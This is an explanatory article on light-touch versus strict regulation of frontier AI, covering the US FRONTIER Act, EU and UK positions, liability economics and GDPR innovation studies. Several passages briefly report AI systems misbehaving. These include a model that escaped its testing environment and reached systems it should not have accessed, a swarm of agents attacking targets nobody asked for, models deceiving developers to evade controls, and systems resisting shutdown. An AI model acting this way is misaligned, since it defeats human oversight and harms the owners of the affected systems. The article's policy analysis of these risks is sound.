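# Light-touch and heavy-handed regulation of advanced AI, and what current law leaves uncovered

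## What it means to regulate advanced AI lightly or strictly

Regulation of advanced AI consists of the laws, official powers and formal agreements that governments use to try to limit the harm the most capable AI models could do. Governments disagree about how much to regulate. Light-touch regulation requires little of a company before it releases a model, usually some disclosure and adherence to voluntary standards, and relies on general law once harm has occurred. Strict regulation, which critics call heavy-handed, requires companies to get permission, prescribes their methods or bans some activities. Most proposals mix the two, so neither label describes them well.

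### Frontier models and who should oversee them

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, and a statute needs something a company can measure, so legislators have mostly settled on computing power, counted as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while American laws and bills mostly use 10²⁶, ten times as many. The count is only a proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test.

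Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the US House on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and had not voted on it by early December. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, without the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not yet signed on to the changes.

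The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad set of data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run, even if it never sells anything.

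Advanced AI is hard to assign to a single regulator because it has so many uses. Most regulators oversee one sector or use, such as aircraft or medicines. The same frontier model can draft a contract, find a flaw in a bank's software and answer a question about a virus, and no sector agency oversees the model as a whole. Congress met the same problem when Obernolte and Trahan first released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The two sponsors split it up, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Some members have suggested a select panel on AI to solve this problem, but incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, as Lau and colleagues note.

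A legislature can leave each use of AI to the regulator that already handles that use, or it can put duties on the developer and put an official in charge of overseeing the model itself. The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write detailed rules and receive reports, while states would keep their own rules for the businesses and people who use models.

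### Before harm and after it

Lawyers call rules that apply before harm occurs ex ante, and rules that assign blame or compensation afterwards ex post. For cars, a requirement to have working brakes is ex ante, and a lawsuit after a crash is ex post. For AI, an ex ante rule could require developers to publish a safety plan before releasing a model. An ex post rule could let a company claim damages after an AI agent (a model that acts on computers with little supervision) breaks into the company's systems.

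Ex post rules let developers choose their own precautions, so officials don't have to guess in advance which ones matter. They work best when the victim can trace the harm to a defendant who can pay for it. Neither condition may hold for the large-scale harms that frontier laws address. The House bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone build or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Damages might exceed what a company owns, and they can't compensate the people killed. Ex ante rules apply before harm occurs, but they work only if officials know which precautions to require for a technology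 that changes within months.

### From lawsuits to bans

Legislators have eight main instruments, which can be ranked roughly by how much each one constrains a developer's decisions.

General liability is the least far-reaching approach. Negligence law, for example, applies to AI companies as it does to furniture makers, without specifying in advance how either should build their products. Congress could expand liability for AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create new grounds to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Voluntary commitments are more specific because companies promise to take particular steps, but no statute penalises them for breaking those promises. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI,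 Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord of this kind with President Donald Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the measures in it as largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

Disclosure is the first step at which an AI-specific law requires developers to do something. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Larger developers would also have to publish a frontier AI framework, their written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers would still make their own safety decisions but would have to disclose them.

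Incident reporting requires developers to tell the government when something goes wrong. The bill covers "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, gave an example in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. She said that an advanced AI system had that same week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it should not have had access to. Incident reporting is partly ex post and partly ex ante, because reports follow one incident but are mainly used to prevent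 the next.

An outside auditor may check only whether a developer follows its own plan, or may judge whether the plan is good enough. The second task is much more intrusive. The FRONTIER Act would give it to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to do this work.

The remaining instruments let the state itself decide whether a model runs. An emergency power lets officials halt a model they find dangerous, while a licensing law bars the developer from proceeding until the government agrees. Licensing is much stricter even if officials would reach the same verdict on every model, because the developer must wait while officials delay or are unsure. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power, but it licenses the verifiers and not the models.

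Under a ban, a developer has no chance to argue that its system should be allowed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. How much such a law forbids depends heavily on how it defines the banned systems. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

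This order ranks measures by how intrusive they are, which can differ from how much they cost. One large verdict could cost a company more than many years of audits. A voluntary step can also cause about as much delay as a compulsory one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company was holding back the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A provisional emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days, only three days longer than Anthropic's delay.

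### Narrow laws can be severe

Two laws that use the same instrument can still differ in who must comply, when the duty begins, who checks compliance, and the penalty for a breach. A law can be light on one of these and strict on another. California's AB 2013 is broad but mild. It requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act is closer to narrow and strict. Its July version sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

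| Tier | Who falls into it | What the tier adds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports; reports of critical safety incidents | The Under Secretary receives the incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Published framework; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use | An independent auditor, every year |
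| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | A licensed IVO, with access to unredacted records at any time |

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, praised the bill in the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office for "focusing only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". That is a fair description of its coverage, but the penalties for those companies can be heavy. Breaches of the reporting and verification duties carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a single violation could cost a developer that only just qualifies as large three years' revenue in 50 days. Such a company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI, however, so it presumably has investors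 it could turn to for money.

The emergency power applies to every tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of any frontier model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and criminal liability if the defiance was willful. The Secretary could therefore order a start-up with no revenue to stop training before it had released anything, even though its ordinary duties amount to a transparency report and the occasional incident report. Whether this counts as light-touch regulation depends on whether one measures the routine duties or the government's power to intervene.

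### Three kinds of regulatory vacuum

People who complain of a regulatory vacuum may mean one of three things, the simplest being that no binding rule addresses the risk. Britain, for example, does not require anyone to report AI incidents and near misses. This is one of ten gaps that a committee of MPs has identified, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

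A rule may also fail to cover the conduct that matters. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese AI developers could rent computing power on the same chips through data centers in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule addressing that loophole until 16 November 2026.

A rule can also exist and cover the conduct but go unenforced. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year, a developer could ignore the duties without risking a fine from the Commission. A new statute would fill the British gap and a better definition would fill the American one, but the European gap needed only an enforcer with legal powers.

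### The position in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that the federal government's main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, while Trump remains president. Several bills and drafts are circulating, some bipartisan, but AP reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus about which core ideas could make it into a final law. Any bill, including the FRONTIER Act, lapses if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

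California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws ahead of Congress, which has not settled whether a federal law should displace them. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a state proposal that would require published safety protocols and incident reports, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

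Britain has no frontier AI bill. A committee of MPs wants one in the next parliamentary session, along with a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and block a model's release. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and he promised to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20. At home, he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, but it has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, WSOC-TV reports.

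## The arguments for restraint and for firm rules

Most people on both sides of the debate accept that advanced AI can do serious harm. They disagree about how well officials can foresee that harm, and about whether a mistaken rule does more damage than having no rule.

### The case for restraint

The policy analyst Adam Thierer uses the phrase "permissionless innovation" for the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that serious harm would follow. One reason for this default is that regulators know too little to set good rules in advance. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the risks of an AI system are hard to work out before people start using it, and that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer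 can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he used to accept much of this. In 2023 and 2024 he saw a high risk that detailed legislation would create pointless paperwork and miss the main dangers, so Anthropic backed disclosure laws instead. He now wants binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models pose real risks to computer security. That evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for the other dangers he lists, since he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow". Still, officials who don't know which precautions work can require companies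 to test their models and publish the results. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements and incident reporting.

An early rule may also fit the technology badly once the technology changes, and by then businesses will have organised themselves around the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk, even though the work in them ranges from deciding claims to turning scanned pages into text. Another law might treat every decision as either automated or not. A company that invented a new way for people to supervise an AI system would then face the same paperwork as a company with no supervision. But Narayanan and Kapoor say the solution is flexible rules rather than no rules. When American aviation regulators set clear requirements for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and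 certified pilots rose quickly.

The British historian of science David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a dilemma behind both of these objections. While a technology is new, governments could change it easily, but they can't tell which of its effects will matter. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that the effects become evident only as companies build products, sell them widely and fit them into social and economic life. By then so many people depend on the technology that changing it is, in Collingridge's words, "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (quoted in Wikipedia, *Collingridge dilemma*, 2016). Advocates of restraint stress how little governments know early on, while advocates of firm rules stress how hard the technology is to control later.

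Companies may also shape strict rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. A large company can spread the cost of a licence over more revenue than a small one can, and can afford more lobbyists. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration makes AI less safe. If licensing leaves only a few models, many products will share the same flaws, as many computers did in the 2000s, when worms could spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

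Light regulation is open to a similar charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Under a voluntary scheme, companies largely choose the rules, so they don't need to capture a regulator. Legislators can limit capture by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties, as the FRONTIER Act does, or by dividing authority among several regulators, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

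President Trump's main objection to regulation is foreign competition. According to the newsletter writer Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), Trump answered Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". How much a rule helps rivals depends on how long it delays American companies and how far behind the rivals are. Romero thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to end the West's lead. But Kapoor and Narayanan say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. If they are right, a year's pause could erase the lead, but a few weeks of testing would not, and publishing a safety plan takes almost no time.

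Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries gain by neglecting safety, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They compare AI with nuclear power. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race in the same way to build power stations, and local safety fears turned many countries against nuclear power. The comparison excludes military AI, where falling behind a rival might matter most.

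Finally, society can protect itself without controlling the models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or other information. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish fraud from marketing, so a rule that makes it refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters and safer browsers work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Companies that make synthetic DNA can likewise screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not AI helped the customer.

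But someone has to build and pay for these defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected, and that the American government's resilience efforts have been underwhelming. Attackers can also use a new model immediately, while a hospital must make slow changes to adopt it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the historical comparison, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI won't necessarily continue to resemble earlier technologies. The reply says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be correct.

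### The case for firm rules

A developer earns the revenue from a model but may not pay for all the harm the model does. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that limits itself can lose customers to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races to the bottom have been extremely common. They cite American meatpacking, steamboats and mining, and say these races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety.

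They also think that the market often rewards caution. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has led on safety and done well commercially, while Uber, notorious for lax safety, had to sell its self-driving unit. But Cruise, a more aggressive rival, fell behind largely because regulators revoked its licence, so regulation as well as the market favoured caution in this case. Customers can also usually tell which company's car crashed, whereas they may never learn which company's model helped a criminal write malicious software.

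If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, many rules set in advance would be unnecessary. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School identifies four considerations that bear on when lawsuits can replace such rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer would escape a lawsuit, and what lawsuits and regulation each cost to run.

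**Knowledge.** Leaving precautions to a company works well when the company understands the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers generally do, since they train the models and hold the test results. But Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do. Governments may also know more than developers about some threats, such as how terrorists try to obtain weapons.

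**Ability to pay.** Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a person or company "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. Such a company has too little reason to be careful, because a disaster with damages far above its assets costs it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. A developer with a market value above $500 billion could in principle pay for very large disasters. But much of that value would rest on expected profits, which might vanish when victims needed the money.

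The developer of a model used in a cyberattack may escape liability, because victims may not know which model the attacker used, and a court may hold the attacker responsible rather than the developer. An easier case is the incident that Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawsuit could in principle deal with a case like this because the developer was identifiable and the economic damage was minimal.

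**Administrative cost.** A regulator costs money every year, whereas courts cost money mostly after something has gone wrong, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits when harms are rare. A regulator for frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to supervise, but it would have to compete with them for experts.

Shavell concluded that society should control typical accidents mainly through liability and directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. For frontier AI, his conditions favour lawsuits when an agent damages one company's files, and safety rules when a disaster could bankrupt the developer. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell showed that rules work less well when regulators lack information, and liability works less well when those who cause harm cannot pay full damages or are not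 sued. Combining the two is therefore generally better than relying on either alone.

One argument for firm rules is that some harms can't be undone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that trying to build superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette", since the companies themselves say that success could end human life. Amodei said last year that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

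Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against the intentions of its developer or user, is a speculative risk. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question. More research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. They published this argument more than a year before the Hugging Face incident. The incident is evidence that misaligned agents can carry out real attacks, but not that they can cause a catastrophe. Amodei's warning assumes much more capable agents that behave just as badly.

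Advocates of firm rules also say that if legislators wait for proof of danger, it may come only when a disaster happens. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an early version of this case, arguing that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. Amodei adds that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a system that can do the work of a country of geniuses.

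The same reasoning could justify almost any restriction, because nobody can prove a new technology harmless. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask advocates where they would stop, and whether they would restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, require approval for every release, or limit researchers' movement between countries. Amodei's June proposal is a partial answer. Under it, the government could block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that speeds up those dangers, and would have to take an outside assessment into account. But Amodei also expects that more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, which is the kind of escalation Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

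### A break-even example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs $3 billion a year and makes a $500 billion disaster less likely. Amodei warns of a disaster of roughly this size, in which a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The rule breaks even when its yearly cost equals the expected damage it prevents. Dividing the $3 billion cost by the $500 billion in damage from a disaster gives 0.006, so the rule must cut the annual probability of disaster by 0.6 percentage points. A cut from 2% to 1.4% would be enough. If the probability started at 0.5%, the rule would cost more than it saved even if it removed the danger.

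A developer worth $50 billion would calculate differently, because the disaster can cost its owners at most $50 billion, a tenth of the total damage. The same cut of 0.6 percentage points is worth $3 billion a year to society but only $300 million to the owners. They would therefore lose money on a precaution that achieved it for $1 billion a year, even though its benefit to society would be three times its cost.

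Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Cut in annual probability needed to break even | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 points | |
| The rule also delays useful products and costs $30 billion a year | 6 points | Fact: how much the rule slows development |
| The disaster does $5 trillion of damage | 0.06 points | Fact: how far the damage would spread |
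| The disaster also kills 50,000 people, with each death counted as a $10 million loss | 0.3 points | Value: how to weigh lives against money |
| Society would pay twice the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe | 0.3 points | Value: how much to pay for security |

Studies of the cost of regulation can narrow the first disagreement, and tests of models can help with the second. Neither can show how much a government should spend to save a life. People's answers to that question differ enormously if the disaster is human extinction. Someone who counts every future person who might have lived can justify almost any cost, though Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calculations with infinite losses tend to lead to absurd conclusions.

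Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole method as well, because nobody has a well-founded probability to put into it. The break-even figure avoids part of that problem, since a legislator can calculate it without knowing how likely the disaster is, but she must still judge whether the rule would cut the probability by that much. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who holds that principle could oppose a licensing law even if it easily passed the break-even test.

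### Irreversible harms and irreversible laws

Harm that is hard to undo is a reason to regulate early, provided the rule is easier to undo than the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three years of research will show whether the $500 billion disaster is possible. If the research shows it is impossible and Congress then repeals the rule, the mistake will have cost $9 billion. A single disaster during those three years would have cost more than 50 times as much.

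The case for acting early is weaker if Congress can't easily repeal the rule. Over 30 years, the same mistake would cost $90 billion. Laws also gain defenders, such as auditors who sell compliance services and large companies whose smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of government power over what people may build and publish, because AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses.

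American precedents have been cited for both restraint and firm rules. The federal government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. By contrast, after the invention of dynamite led to widespread terrorism, the country accepted an expansion of FBI surveillance.

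To deal with both kinds of irreversibility, Collingridge thought that governments should put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into keeping their decisions reversible, flexible and easy to correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite his dilemma but engage much less deeply with his work. A statute with an expiry date, or a compute threshold that officials must review, would fit Collingridge's advice better than a permanent licensing system. Publishing a model's weights conflicts with it, because nobody can recall the copies.

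### Who holds which position

The Trump administration prefers restraint. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, and in its legislative framework of March 2026 the White House called on Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of those goals directly concerns catastrophic risk. But the administration has not rejected all oversight. Amodei welcomed one of Trump's executive orders as an incremental step towards a greater role for government, but argued that it should make testing mandatory.

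Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing and bans on open-weight models, but they support transparency, audits and protection for whistleblowers. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their essay also allows for laws against the present harms of AI, such as deepfakes.

Amodei now wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators inside companies with employee-level access. It would also slow development at the frontier and limit how far AI systems can go in building their own successors. He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier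 Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls even the standards that Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate".

Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology companies can't reliably police themselves. Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. Some Republicans have also proposed slowing AI down, despite Trump's opposition. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

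## What studies find about the costs of regulation

Advocates of light-touch regulation say that the largest cost of regulating is the innovation it prevents. Economists can't count products that were never made, so they count investment deals, new products or patents and estimate how many there would have been without a given rule. The most detailed studies deal with privacy and employment law. For AI there are mainly forecasts, several of them from groups that lobby against the rules.

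### Investment in European start-ups after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations may use personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman examined the GDPR's effect on venture capital, using deals from January 2014 to April 2019. They compared the change in the EU with the change in the United States over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affects both places equally, such as a worldwide fall in interest rates. After enforcement began, the number of monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS (2021).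 A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result. The fall was larger, about 31%, among ventures that relied heavily on data, as one would expect if the GDPR caused it.

After the GDPR took effect, foreign investors pulled back from EU ventures more than domestic investors did. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, report that deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2% relative to the United States, while deals with investors from the venture's own country fell by 12.1%. They suggest that local investors knew better how strictly officials would enforce the law and what compliance would cost. If so, some of the decline came from uncertainty, which a regulator can reduce by explaining early what it expects. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found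 that American investors also became less likely to lead European funding rounds or to finance them alone.

The 26.1% fall is measured relative to the United States, so it can overstate the share of deals that Europe lost. If an investor backs a start-up in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses a deal and the United States gains one, so the gap grows by two. The data end less than a year after enforcement began, and the effect was largest in the first six months. Deals are also an imperfect measure of innovation. Some of the missing ventures would have failed, and others may have depended on uses of data that the EU wanted to stop.

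### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

The apps that left had few users, with a combined market share of about 3.3%. The missing new apps mattered more, because they probably included many future successes. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. It would have fallen much less if developers had known in advance which apps would succeed and dropped only the weak ones. The economists estimated from the decline in new apps that the GDPR would eventually cut consumer surplus, the value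 that people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

The study's weakness is its lack of a control group. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the developer is based, so it may have affected apps everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, while the rates for six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either the GDPR affected apps worldwide or something else caused them to leave.

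Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think that Google removed many of the apps that left the Play Store. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Thousands of developers are unlikely to have withdrawn their apps on the same day, but Google could have deleted them. Apple's App Store, to which the GDPR applied equally, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters afterwards, continuing an earlier decline. The Oxford researchers attribute the removals to a clean-up of outdated apps that Google announced in December 2017. However, Google's technical deadlines fell in the second half of 2018, too late to explain the losses that spring. Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. That could explain why Janßen and colleagues found that apps that asked for sensitive permissions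 were about twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter.

This objection is weaker against the fall in new apps, because new releases also halved on Apple's store, which a Google clean-up can't explain. The estimate of what consumers lost depends on new releases, not removals. But a maturing market could have slowed releases on both stores. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. So the GDPR clearly had some effect, but the survey doesn't show that it led to the removal of a third of all apps.

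### A threshold at 50 employees

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it takes on new duties, including setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study how rules that apply only above a certain company size affect patenting. Its main sample covers 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007, all of which started with 10 to 100 employees.

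The share of companies with a patent generally rises with company size, but it drops just below 50 employees. When foreign demand for a company's exports grew for reasons outside its control, a 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1% on average. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because they were reluctant to reach 50.

Aghion and colleagues built a mathematical model of how firms grow to extend their findings from these companies to the whole economy. In the model, the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The 5.7% figure therefore depends on the model as well as the data. The rules discouraged incremental patents but not radical ones. A company that is going to grow past the size threshold anyway has a reason to do so with an innovation big enough to justify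 the extra duties.

The tiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect. A start-up that has spent $1.5 billion on AI but earns $45 million, just under the revenue line for a "large" developer, would have a reason to delay a product. Any developer could stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations. But a developer that has spent billions of its investors' money can't stay small for long, whereas a French employer could stay at 49 workers indefinitely. If the French result on radical patents also applies to AI, the companies attempting the largest advances would be the least likely to hold back.

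### Forecasts for AI laws

ACT (2025), a trade association for app developers, cites an EU-funded study for the claim that compliance makes up 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That study, which Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the European Commission in 2021, compared about €29,000 of compliance work with a system that cost €170,000 to develop. It assumed that the developer wasn't already doing any of the required work. It covered the Commission's original plan for high-risk uses such as hiring, before the EU added duties for general-purpose models. Applying the percentage to a frontier model would be a mistake, because the cost of compliance work such as writing a risk assessment doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training.

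Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The institute made this forecast before the law was due to take effect, and the law deals with discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk. Governments also have reasons to produce large numbers. In November 2025, the European Commission was promoting its own proposal, the Digital Omnibus, a package simplifying EU digital rules, when it said the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers data and cybersecurity rules as well as AI.

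Delayed products are easier to observe. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 and in the EU five months later. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In both cases Europeans got the product months later, but neither delay came from a rule about frontier safety. A company that dislikes a law may also exaggerate how much delay the law made necessary.

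### The $600 billion estimate

A far larger estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), written by the association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, claims that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure is not an independent estimate.

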